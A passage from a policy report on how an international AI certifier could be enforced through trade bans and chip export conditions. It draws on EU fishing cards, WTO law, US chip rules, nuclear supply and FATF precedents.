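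The Commission first sends a country's authorities a questionnaire, usually has a sample of certificates analysed, and visits with the government's agreement. Most countries with shortcomings correct them at this informal stage. If a country doesn't, the Commission can issue a formal warning, called a "yellow card", with an action plan and an initial deadline of six months. The European Union's regulation requires the warning to include reasons and supporting evidence, and gives the country a right to reply. The Commission must also consider a developing country's capacity.

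If the country still does too little, the Commission can issue a "red card", and member states must then reject all fish caught by that country's vessels. If the failure concerns only one species or stock, the ban can be limited to it. Once the Council, which represents the member governments, lists the country, EU companies may no longer buy its fishing vessels and EU boats may no longer fish in its waters. The Council removes the country from the list when the country has fixed the problem and taken steps that should keep it fixed.

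By the time of the auditors' report, the Commission had issued 27 yellow cards and lifted 14 of them. Six countries had moved from a yellow card to a red one, and three of those had come off the list.

### Thailand's reforms

The European Commission gave Thailand a yellow card in April 2015, the same spring that ICAO's findings hurt the country's airlines. Commission officials had visited three times since 2011, according to *EU–Third Country Dialogue on IUU Fishing* (illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing) by Naiki and Rakpong (2022). They found that Thailand had no national system for tracking its vessels and that its fisheries law dated from 1947. On the day it announced Thailand's card, the Commission cleared South Korea and the Philippines, which had reformed their laws after earlier warnings (European Commission, *EU acts on illegal fishing*, 2015).

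Thailand's military government published a new fisheries act within a week, but the act left the main EU concerns unresolved. In November the government issued a much stricter ordinance under an emergency procedure that doesn't require a prior parliamentary hearing. Commercial vessels of 30 gross tonnage or more had to carry tracking devices, and inspectors began checking these vessels as they entered and left the 32 busiest ports. By July 2018 there had been 4,448 cases, with fines of more than €10.5 million, or only about €2,400 per case, although owners could face fines of at least €500,000 for the most serious offences. The Commission lifted the card in January 2019.

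Fear of losing sales can't fully explain these reforms. The EU was only Thailand's fourth-largest market for fishery products, with about 6% of exports by value in 2019–2020. Naiki and Rakpong also credit the Commission's expertise, its checks in Thai ports, and its decision to bring up the treatment of workers on fishing boats, which the EU regulation doesn't cover. The military government also wanted to improve its image. An AI certifier that kept sending skilled people might similarly get more reform from a government than the size of the threatened market would suggest.

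The Commission's recommendations to Thailand remain confidential. This may have made it easier for Thai officials to accept criticism, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the Commission treats countries equally. The same secrecy would be a problem for the IAIO if an uncertified state accused it of favouring its members.

Some of the reforms did not last. In September 2025 both houses of Thailand's parliament approved softer penalties and agreed to let vessels transfer catches at sea again, though the changes still needed royal endorsement, according to SeafoodSource's *Thai Parliament passes controversial amendments to Fisheries Law*. A separate regulation had already removed the requirement for support and transport vessels to carry tracking devices. Commercial fishing companies had lobbied for relief from the 2015 law, and the yellow card that had discouraged such relief had been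 lifted.

Vietnam has had its yellow card since October 2017, and the Commission has inspected it five times (Tuoi Tre News). In October 2026 the Vietnamese government said it had met 31 of 38 recommendations and hoped to lose the card by the end of the year (Việt Nam News, *Việt Nam intensifies efforts to combat illegal fishing*). A red card could cost the country's seafood industry an estimated $480 million a year (WTO Center, *Seafood exports could lose half a billion USD per year*). The Commission evidently prefers to keep warning a large supplier. Naiki and Rakpong note that the EU depends on imported seafood and gains nothing from the ban itself.

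### What the cards did to trade

Kim and Lim (2024), in *Economic impacts of the European Union carding system on global fish trade*, find that a country's fish exports to the EU fall by 23% on average after a yellow card and by 83% after a red one, about the same effect as tariffs of 5% and 43%. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. *Effects of the EU's Carding System for IUU Fishing*, which covers 26 carded countries from 2004 to 2020, also finds a significant fall in trade.

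The yellow-card figure is more surprising, because a yellow card restricts nothing. Buyers may worry that a red card will follow, and some authorities examine the paperwork more closely. Denmark, for example, checks all imports from yellow-carded countries in depth. Part of the fall could have other causes, since the Commission warns countries whose fisheries are already in trouble. In Thailand, the loss of EU tariff preferences and a disease in fish farms also reduced exports.

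A red card applies to the vessel's flag, so it probably doesn't stop a country's exports completely. The country can still sell farmed fish or process fish caught by foreign boats. No international law prevents owners from registering their boats in another country and continuing to export to the EU. AI developers could similarly move their legal headquarters to a certified state while keeping the same staff in the same offices.

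Neither study shows how much illegal fishing the cards prevented. Fourteen of the 27 carded countries traded little or no fish with the EU, so an import ban threatened them very little. The Commission targets such countries anyway because some let foreign owners register boats and then fail to supervise the boats.

Enforcement inside the EU is uneven too. In 2019 national authorities received about 285,000 catch certificates and rejected 29 imports. The low number of rejections may not mean that nearly all the fish was legal, because EU auditors found that some checks were very light. Sweden did not check certificates from one "low-risk" country that supplied over 80% of its imports. Once one member state has accepted a shipment, the owner can sell it anywhere in the EU, so importers have a reason to choose the state with the weakest checks. Since January 2026 importers and authorities have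 had to use a common database for the certificates, which should at least make it harder to use the same certificate twice. Countries that banned uncertified AI would need a similar system, or software companies would bring banned models in through the country with the weakest checks.

### Refrigerators, circuit boards and cotton

Many countries closed their markets together under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol's parties banned imports of the main chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and later banned listed products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A car designed with AI tools would pose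 the same difficulty for customs officers as the circuit boards.

By 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol. The threat of losing trade probably helped, but so did a fund that paid developing countries' costs and the arrival of affordable substitutes. The parties could exempt a non-party that proved it was following the rules. An AI agreement could copy this exemption, so that a state with a good regulator wouldn't lose its market just because it had political objections to joining.

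Bans on goods made with forced labour go further, because they depend on how a product was made, even if the product itself shows no sign of it. As of February 2025, the United States was enforcing 51 orders that let customs detain suspect goods until the importer shows that no forced labour was involved, according to the University of Nottingham's *Background Briefing*. Most applied to particular companies' goods, but one covered all cotton from Turkmenistan. Canada has had a ban since 2020 and has been criticised for reporting hardly any enforcement. An EU regulation that takes effect at the end of 2027 will cover components as well as finished goods.

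Making the importer prove the origin would help with AI too, because a manufacturer can find out which model its supplier used much more easily than a customs officer can. But the cotton in a shirt may have passed through several countries, and exporters can send suspect goods to countries without a ban. Suppliers may also hide problems for fear of losing business. The University of Nottingham describes the evidence on the bans' effectiveness as limited and mixed. AI suppliers would have the same reasons to hide an uncertified model, and software is easier to relabel than cotton.

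### What trade law would require

Most countries that might join or face such a ban belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on goods, the GATT, forbids most import bans and requires members to treat similar products from all other members equally. A rule that admits a car with a driving model from one country and rejects a similar car from another would almost certainly breach these duties. The importing government would have to justify it under one of the agreement's exceptions.

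The most promising exception covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". It might apply to models that could help someone make a biological weapon, but would be hard to extend to a customer-service chatbot. A challenger could also argue that a ban is not necessary because the importing country could test each model instead. The importing country would then have to show that tests miss too much, and could cite the difficulties that METR and others have had in measuring recent models.

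The closest ruling concerns a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from drowning in nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country may sometimes make imports depend on the exporting country's policies. It found that the American law fell within an exception for conserving natural resources, but that the United States had applied the law in an arbitrary and unjustifiable way. A ban on AI products couldn't use that exception.

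The Appellate Body objected that the United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, without considering whether a different one would protect turtles equally well. American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others, and had given some much longer to adapt. They had refused certificates without a hearing, written reasons or an appeal. They had also turned away shrimp caught with the approved turtle-safe nets if the boats came from an uncertified country. The United States changed its practice, and in 2001 the Appellate Body rejected a further complaint from Malaysia. It ruled that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but could keep its ban without reaching an agreement.

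The IAIO could meet most of these demands. It could accept different kinds of AI law that work equally well, offer membership talks to everyone, and give written reasons and a right of appeal. The EU's fishing regulation already provides for notice, evidence and a reply. The objection about turtle-safe boats is harder to answer, because the IAIO would turn away a careful developer if its government had failed the audit. Members could let the developer prove its model's safety separately. That would be fairer and legally safer, but a government whose best companies could still export would have less reason to reform.

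Governments might prefer to invoke national security. The GATT's security exception mainly covers nuclear materials, military supplies, and action in war or another "emergency in international relations". WTO panels have ruled since 2019 that they can review whether such an emergency exists, a view the United States rejects. A ban on AI products from dozens of uncertified countries, many of them friendly with the importer, would be hard to defend as a response to an emergency.

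A chatbot subscription is probably a service, so a different agreement, the GATS, would apply. WTO members must generally treat services from all other members equally, but they must open their markets only in sectors where they have promised to. Many have made promises on computer services, and lawyers would argue about whether these cover AI models. The GATS also lets a country recognise another's licences or certificates if it gives other members an adequate chance to show that theirs deserve the same treatment. Members have never settled whether a download is a good or a service, so the status of model weights is uncertain.

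A determined government might bar the products even if its legal case is weak. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. The other side may then retaliate without waiting for the WTO's permission.

### Narrower penalties

A full ban would also be expensive for the country that imposed it. Suppose its companies spend $100 million a year on a model from an uncertified country, and the nearest certified substitute costs 40% more. They would pay an extra $40 million a year, plus the cost of rewriting and retesting their software. If the developer earned $20 million a year in profit on those sales, the ban would cost the importing country at least twice as much as it cost the developer. If several large markets acted together, each country's cost would be smaller relative to the developer's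 loss, because each would pay only for its own substitutes while the developer lost customers in all of them.

Excluding uncertified models from government contracts would cost less and be much easier to enforce. A ministry can require a supplier to name every model in its product, inspect the records, and cancel the contract if the supplier lied. The GATT's rule on equal treatment of domestic and foreign goods exempts government purchases. The WTO's procurement agreement binds only the minority of members that have signed it, and only for the contracts they listed. Public procurement is also large enough to matter, at roughly an eighth of GDP in OECD countries. But private companies and individuals could still use uncertified models, so a procurement rule would do little to keep out a dangerous one.

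Governments could add bans in a few areas where they already inspect products closely, such as medical devices, self-driving cars and software for power grids. They could also copy the yellow card and publish a warning first, and the warning alone might persuade some buyers to buy elsewhere. For chatbots and downloadable weights, governments would do better to act against a particular dangerous model, as aviation regulators did with the 737 MAX, than to try to keep out everything from one country.

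None of these measures would put much pressure on a state that exports no AI, although that state might still need to import chips.

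## Making AI chip exports depend on the importing country's regulation

Almost every country that wants to run large AI models must import the chips, and very few companies can supply them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Governments would mainly have to supervise these companies and their distributors to cut off an uncertified state's supply, whereas a ban on AI products would involve every importer of cars, scanners and software.

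Chips are also physical goods, so a seller can find out who the buyer is and refuse to ship them. Unlike an import ban, refusing to export chips costs the exporting country little while other buyers are waiting for them, though it would cost more if supply exceeded demand.

The United States already requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to about 45 countries, with some exceptions, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, even after another company has built them into a server. Washington could therefore make exports depend on certification, as the IAIO's designers suggest, by adding a condition to licences it already issues. So far, American chip rules have mostly focused on who ends up using the chips.

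### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration tried to set export terms for the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, introduced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some closed models (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). These controls became known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

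The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could get almost nothing. The middle tier included all other countries, such as India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a licence for a middle-tier country would depend on whether the country had used up its quota.

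That quota was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's computing power. It equalled about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and had to last until the end of 2027. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each company, needed no licence and did not count towards the quota.

Data-centre operators could avoid the quotas by getting approval from BIS. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes two kinds of approval. A company that came from an allied country and met high security standards could obtain "universal" status and build in many countries, but it could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. Other companies could apply for "national" status, which allowed up to about 320,000 advanced chips in one country over two years.

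A middle-tier government could also double its country's quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. This was the closest the rule came to rewarding a state for its laws. However, the security standards mainly protected chips and model weights from theft and diversion. A government could have signed the agreement without requiring anyone to test a model before release.

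Most of the duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Days earlier, after protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, as BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms. The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether a government would change its laws to get more chips.

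### Renting chips abroad

The rule that ended the AI Diffusion Rule also created new controls. BIS released it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It targets Chinese companies' use of chips that they were not allowed to buy but could rent from data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

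The TPP of a chip is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the limit faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 333 of them would be enough.

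WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low", since the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed small orders of more than twice that size. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips, but 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days. The IAIO proposal suggested requiring a model licence at that amount of training computation. A restricted company could therefore stay below the American threshold and still train a model that the IAIO proposal would have a regulator examine.

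Operators can't avoid the rule by dividing chips between connected sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that share work. The rule seems to leave a gap for unconnected sites, though. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of several independent operators, which would be awkward for training one large model but good enough for running copies of it.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule can also cover a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre won't say who owns its customers, BIS presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

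Chips that a data centre installed years ago can come under the rule if the operator starts renting them to restricted companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even if the operator had no part in the original import. Operators that already served such companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and may still change the rule.

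### Different terms for different countries

Besides the worldwide control on data centres, the rule sets terms for particular destinations:

| Where the chips are going | Terms |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | BIS presumes refusal, but considers some less powerful chips for China and Macau case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | BIS decides case by case; buyers with American headquarters or parents need no licence if the supplier reports monthly |
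| United Arab Emirates | BIS presumes approval; buyers on a pre-approved list need no licence |
| Most other countries on older US lists of national-security or missile-technology concerns | BIS presumes approval |
| Everywhere else | No licence for the destination itself |

On paper, Singapore now faces a stricter review than countries the United States has long monitored over missile technology. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face other penalties, including restrictions on their exports to the United States, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

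BIS chose the five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips might end up with restricted users. National Law Review (2026) lists what BIS will consider in each licence application: the effect on American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. BIS will therefore judge foreign regulators, much as the FAA does in aviation, but only those who control exports.

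These criteria don't measure how well a country oversees AI. Singapore's evaluation institute led part of the international network's joint testing of AI agents, but that work isn't counted. The United Arab Emirates got its better terms in July 2026, after a 2025 agreement with Washington in which it promised to strengthen safeguards against diversion and to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. Of these two promises, only the one on diversion resembles anything an auditor would check.

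A country that wants to leave the list has little guidance and no equivalent of FATF's action plans. A&O Shearman explains how Commerce can add a country but mentions no procedure for removing one. If a country improves its export controls, its buyers might still get licences more easily, since BIS considers those controls in every application. But the decision also depends on American foreign policy, which better export controls can't change.

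### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia has a lot to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know who is behind each data centre, and that 55 of 117 approved projects are running.

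The minister said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then sent them abroad. He had no plans at the time to investigate Speedmatrix, a local company whose Singaporean parent, Megaspeed, faced allegations of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Less than two weeks later, the minister said Malaysian agencies were checking Speedmatrix and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

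American pressure probably explains much of this, though Malaysia had begun to act earlier. It introduced controls on exports of American AI chips in July 2025, according to *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Singapore has responded more cautiously, saying that it does not condone companies that use their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and that it was reviewing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

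Malaysia's plan would help BIS more than it would help an AI regulator. Data centres will have to declare only chips that are subject to American controls, so a data centre that used only Chinese chips would have nothing to declare. The parts of the plan announced so far don't cover what customers train or whether anyone tests their models.

The plan has gaps even as a check on diversion. The ministry doesn't yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, and Parliament isn't due to receive the bill until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Many operators only provide the building and the power, so they may not know who uses the computers. An analyst at MBSB Research suggested starting with a confidential reporting system, because most operators have promised their clients secrecy.

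Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* casts doubt on whether electricity figures can reveal smuggling without physical inspections. A rough calculation supports this. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 750 of them use about one megawatt. In a 100-megawatt data centre, an ordinary change in workload could hide their disappearance. An inspector would do better to compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and then look for the chips on site.

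### Conditions on nuclear supply

Nuclear exporters have attached conditions to their sales for much longer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply to the material. Under these safeguards, the importing country keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check them.

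Under the early conditions, a country could accept safeguards on its imports and still run other facilities in secret. The danger of weak conditions became clear in 1974, when India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that had put all their nuclear material under safeguards.

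This arrangement has two advantages over the American chip rule. An independent body does the inspecting, so a buyer doesn't have to satisfy each supplier's intelligence agencies separately. The main condition, having the required safeguards agreement in force, is also public and the same for every country, so a country that wants a reactor knows what it has to sign.

Exporters have still made exceptions for political reasons. In 2008, after heavy lobbying by the United States, the group exempted India from the condition, although India had never joined the treaty and was keeping its nuclear weapons. China has built reactors in Pakistan since joining the group in 2004, arguing that an older agreement covered them. The group works by consensus and its guidelines are not legally binding, so the other members could do little about this.

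The precedent is also narrower than supporters of AI certification might hope. Nuclear suppliers have shown that exporters can make sales depend on outside inspection, but safeguards inspectors check whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons, which is much closer to checking for chip diversion than to assessing the quality of a regulator. Safeguards reveal very little about whether a country's reactors are safe, and the IAEA's reviews of nuclear regulators are separate and voluntary.

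### Adding a certificate to the licence

The simplest change would be for BIS to make the IAIO's audit result one factor in its licence reviews. This would require few new procedures, but officials could let any foreign-policy concern outweigh the result. Under a firmer rule, BIS would presume approval for certified states and refusal for large orders from uncertified ones, and would publish its reasons for any exception.

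The rule would also have to specify which countries need a certificate. Suppose a developer from an uncertified country rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia, which is certified. Malaysia's regulator can inspect the building, but the developer's staff and safety records are elsewhere. If only Malaysia needed a certificate, developers from uncertified countries could avoid the requirement by renting computing power abroad. Exporters would therefore have to check the developer's country too, as the November rule already requires them to do for restricted companies.

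The United States would have to end, or at least narrow, its exemption for American companies. At present an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a local rival needs one. If the exemption continued under certification, a government that failed the audit could still host huge data centres as long as American companies owned them, and only its own companies would suffer. Those companies might lobby for a better regulator, or rent computing power from the American ones.

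Small orders should probably be exempt from the condition. A hospital or university that needs 50 chips has little influence over its government's AI policy, and 50 chips could hardly train a frontier model. But the size limit for the exemption would have to apply to a buyer's total purchases, or a large operator could avoid the condition by placing hundreds of small orders through different companies.

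A state that failed its audit would need a way to qualify later. The IAIO could list its faults and set a date for another audit, and exporters could release some chips as the state corrected the faults. Otherwise a government might spend money on testers and inspectors and find, as Malaysia and Singapore may, that nobody has said what would be enough to get the chips.

### Smuggling, substitutes and politics

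Chips that a country already has keep working after exports stop. The change-of-use provision gives BIS a legal claim over them, but BIS's main threat is to withhold future chips, which won't worry an operator that expects none. A cutoff does put the country further behind each year. If it had 4% of the world's AI computing power when it was cut off, and everyone else's doubled each year, its share would fall to about 1% after two years. That would matter a great deal to a government that wanted a competitive AI industry, but less for safety, because better training methods would let the old chips produce more capable models.

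Smuggling weakens the threat further. The 758 H100s in the earlier calculation come in about 95 servers, which would fit in one or two lorries. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Outsiders know too little to narrow that range much. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies said that most of the smuggling cases reported in the past two years went through Southeast Asia. Technical tracking might help, but an uncertified state would have no reason to help investigators find chips that its own companies had smuggled in.

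An uncertified state could also look for another supplier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the American caps would push middle-tier countries towards open-source AI, to which China is the leading contributor. This objection is only partly convincing, since open models need chips too, but it becomes much stronger if Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei can export AI chips in large numbers. A buyer might accept a slower chip to avoid an audit, especially for running models rather than training them.

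Loss of business would hurt some countries long before they switched suppliers. NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, citing The Edge Malaysia, reports that shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell nearly 20% the day after the November rule came out. CNA's analysis forecasts months of delay for some new projects, because lenders won't release money until they know when the chips will arrive. Uncertainty about licences can evidently hurt countries even if BIS approves most of them. This makes the threat stronger, but it also harms countries that are trying to comply.

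The November rule may not survive in its present form. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen before.

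Perhaps the most serious weakness is that the exporter has other aims. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on selling H200-class chips to buyers in China that meet certain conditions. The new policy (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of each product to half the amount sold for use in the United States and requires buyers to screen remote users. President Trump had already said that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. A government that accepts this trade-off with its main rival could also sell chips to an uncertified state that offered a large enough investment, or refuse them to a certified one during a tariff dispute. Either decision would give other governments less reason to submit to an audit.

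## Why certification binds dependent states more than leading AI powers

A government deciding whether to meet an international standard can compare what it would lose by failing with what it would cost to pass. It complies when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that auditors find a failure and other states punish it, *L* is the loss from exclusion, and *C* is the cost of compliance, including the salaries of inspectors and testers. For a country with frontier developers, *C* also includes any lead in AI the country gives up by making those developers test more and release later.

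A government will punish another state's failure only if what it would lose by doing so, *K*, is less than what it would gain, such as greater safety. If no government would gain enough, *p* will be close to zero even when the audit is perfect.

### Two invented countries

Suppose a chip importer has an economy of $400 billion and has attracted many foreign data centres. A frontier power has an economy of $30 trillion, makes its own chips and hosts several leading developers. The figures below are invented, and the sums of money are annual.

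| | Chip importer | Frontier power |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishment (*p*) | 50% | 5% |
| Loss from exclusion (*L*) | $4 billion (1% of GDP) | $60 billion (0.2% of GDP) |
| Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost of compliance (*C*) | $0.4 billion (0.1% of GDP) | $90 billion (0.3% of GDP) |
| Other states' cost of punishing it (*K*) | $0.1 billion | $150 billion |
| Other states' gain from punishing it | $0.5 billion | $20 billion |

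The importer complies because spending $0.4 billion avoids an expected loss of $2 billion, and it would comply at any *p* above 10%. The frontier power would have to give up $90 billion to avoid an expected loss of $3 billion. It wouldn't comply even if punishment were certain, since *L* is smaller than *C*.

All four quantities make certification less binding on the frontier power than on the importer. The frontier power would lose more dollars but a much smaller share of its economy, because it has its own chips and a large home market. Compliance is a greater burden for it because slower releases might let a rival catch up. Chip exporters can sell the importer's chips to somebody else, so punishing the importer costs them little. Countries that stopped using the frontier power's models would have to replace them and might face retaliation. This high *K* is the main reason *p* is low.

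The result is most sensitive to *C*. Suppose $88 billion of the frontier power's $90 billion cost is the value of the lead it would give up. If its leaders came to think that the lead was worth nothing, or that their own developers' models endangered people at home, *C* would fall to $2 billion or less, and the same 5% chance of punishment would be enough to make it comply.

Real leading powers are also less self-sufficient. The United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its best chips, so Taiwan could in theory do great harm to the United States. But Taiwan depends on American support for its defence and earns a great deal from those chips. Its own *K* is so high that it would be very unlikely to cut off the United States over a failed audit.

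### Ten years of bad marks on company ownership

FATF offers a test of whether certification binds a leading power, because it has criticised the United States for ten years over the same weakness. Criminals can hide money behind companies whose true owners nobody has recorded. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found serious gaps in American law that kept investigators from getting accurate ownership information in time. FATF rated the country "non-compliant" on its Recommendation about company ownership and placed it in "enhanced follow-up", which requires more frequent progress reports but is separate from the grey list.

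Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. In January 2024, companies began reporting their owners' names to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. Two months later, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the rating to "largely compliant". According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the upgrade was due partly to the act and partly to a rule that makes banks identify the owners of corporate customers.

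In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies and American owners from reporting. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, urged the Treasury in *Corporate Transparency* (2026) to address the resulting gaps, but FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Charles Pycraft, a commentator on offshore finance who quotes the documents at length, reports in *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026) that American companies had already filed about 15 million reports and that FinCEN plans to delete the information about Americans. FinCEN cites privacy and information security, concerns that many commenters on the exemption had also raised.

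FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. The country achieved high or substantial effectiveness on nine of the 11 outcomes and met 30 of the 40 Recommendations fully or largely, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). But its effectiveness on company ownership was "low", as in 2016. The ownership reporting rule now covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, although Congress meant it to cover about 32 million companies. FATF also rated the supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and similar professions "low". It kept the United States in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to carry out a list of reforms.

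The OECD criticised the United States too, finding it in June only partially compliant with its duties on ownership information (Pinner, 2026, *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency*). Neither body's criticism seems to have alarmed the Treasury. On 17 November, less than three weeks after FATF's members adopted their report, the Treasury proposed to make permanent a relaxation that lets banks collect ownership information from existing customers less often. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes this change because collecting the same facts repeatedly has little value. The change may well be sensible, but a government worried about being listed would probably have started with the gaps FATF had criticised.

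The rest of the evaluation also fits the model. FATF praised American law enforcement, financial supervision and use of targeted sanctions. The United States has its own reasons to do these things well, so FATF's rules on them require little that it wouldn't do anyway.

### Who ends up on the grey list

Before the results came out, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether FATF would ever grey-list the United States. FATF probably didn't need to consider doing so under its own criteria. The country had weak ratings on ten Recommendations and two outcomes, while a referral requires weak ratings on 15 Recommendations or at least six outcomes. A small country with the same marks would also have avoided referral, unless it had failed three of the six key Recommendations, which don't include the one on company ownership.

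The inequality comes more from the criteria, which count how many parts of a country's system are weak but ignore how much harm each weakness does abroad. Americans filed more than five million applications to form companies in 2025, according to *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor*, a Turkish news report. Its headline suggests that the United States is on the grey list, but the country is only in enhanced follow-up. The British Virgin Islands, a small territory that earns much of its income from registering companies, is on the grey list.

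Banks would also react differently if FATF did list the United States. A European bank can apply extra checks to customers from grey-listed Kenya at little cost to itself. It couldn't do the same with American banks, because almost nine in ten foreign-exchange trades involve the dollar.

Some rich and influential places have still been on the grey list. The United Arab Emirates, which includes the financial centre of Dubai, was on it from 2022 to 2024. Türkiye and South Africa have also been on it, although both belong to the G20 and FATF. South Africa came off in October 2025, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency* (2025). The list in Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) includes Monaco, which left in October.

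New York, London, Zurich, Hong Kong and Singapore have never been on the list in its present form. Some of them are in countries that earned good evaluations, so their absence doesn't prove favouritism. Russia is a clearer sign of political limits. FATF (2026) shows Russia's membership as suspended since February 2023, but the country is on neither list.

An AI certifier might influence more than the poorest states. The United Arab Emirates and South Africa both carried out FATF's action plans, and countries of similar weight might meet an AI certifier's requirements to keep their supply of chips. The few states it could not expect to influence would include those where most frontier AI developers are based.

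### Buying an anonymous company by email

FATF's standard requires countries to make firms that set up companies identify their customers, but official ratings can miss what happens when a customer asks for something improper. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in an experiment described in their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted a company with hidden owners, they sent more than 7,000 emails to over 3,700 such firms in about 180 countries.

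The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some came from a customer in a country with little corruption, and others from someone whose background should have suggested corruption or terrorism. Some mentioned the international rules, and others offered extra money for secrecy. The researchers recorded whether each reply asked for proper proof of identity.

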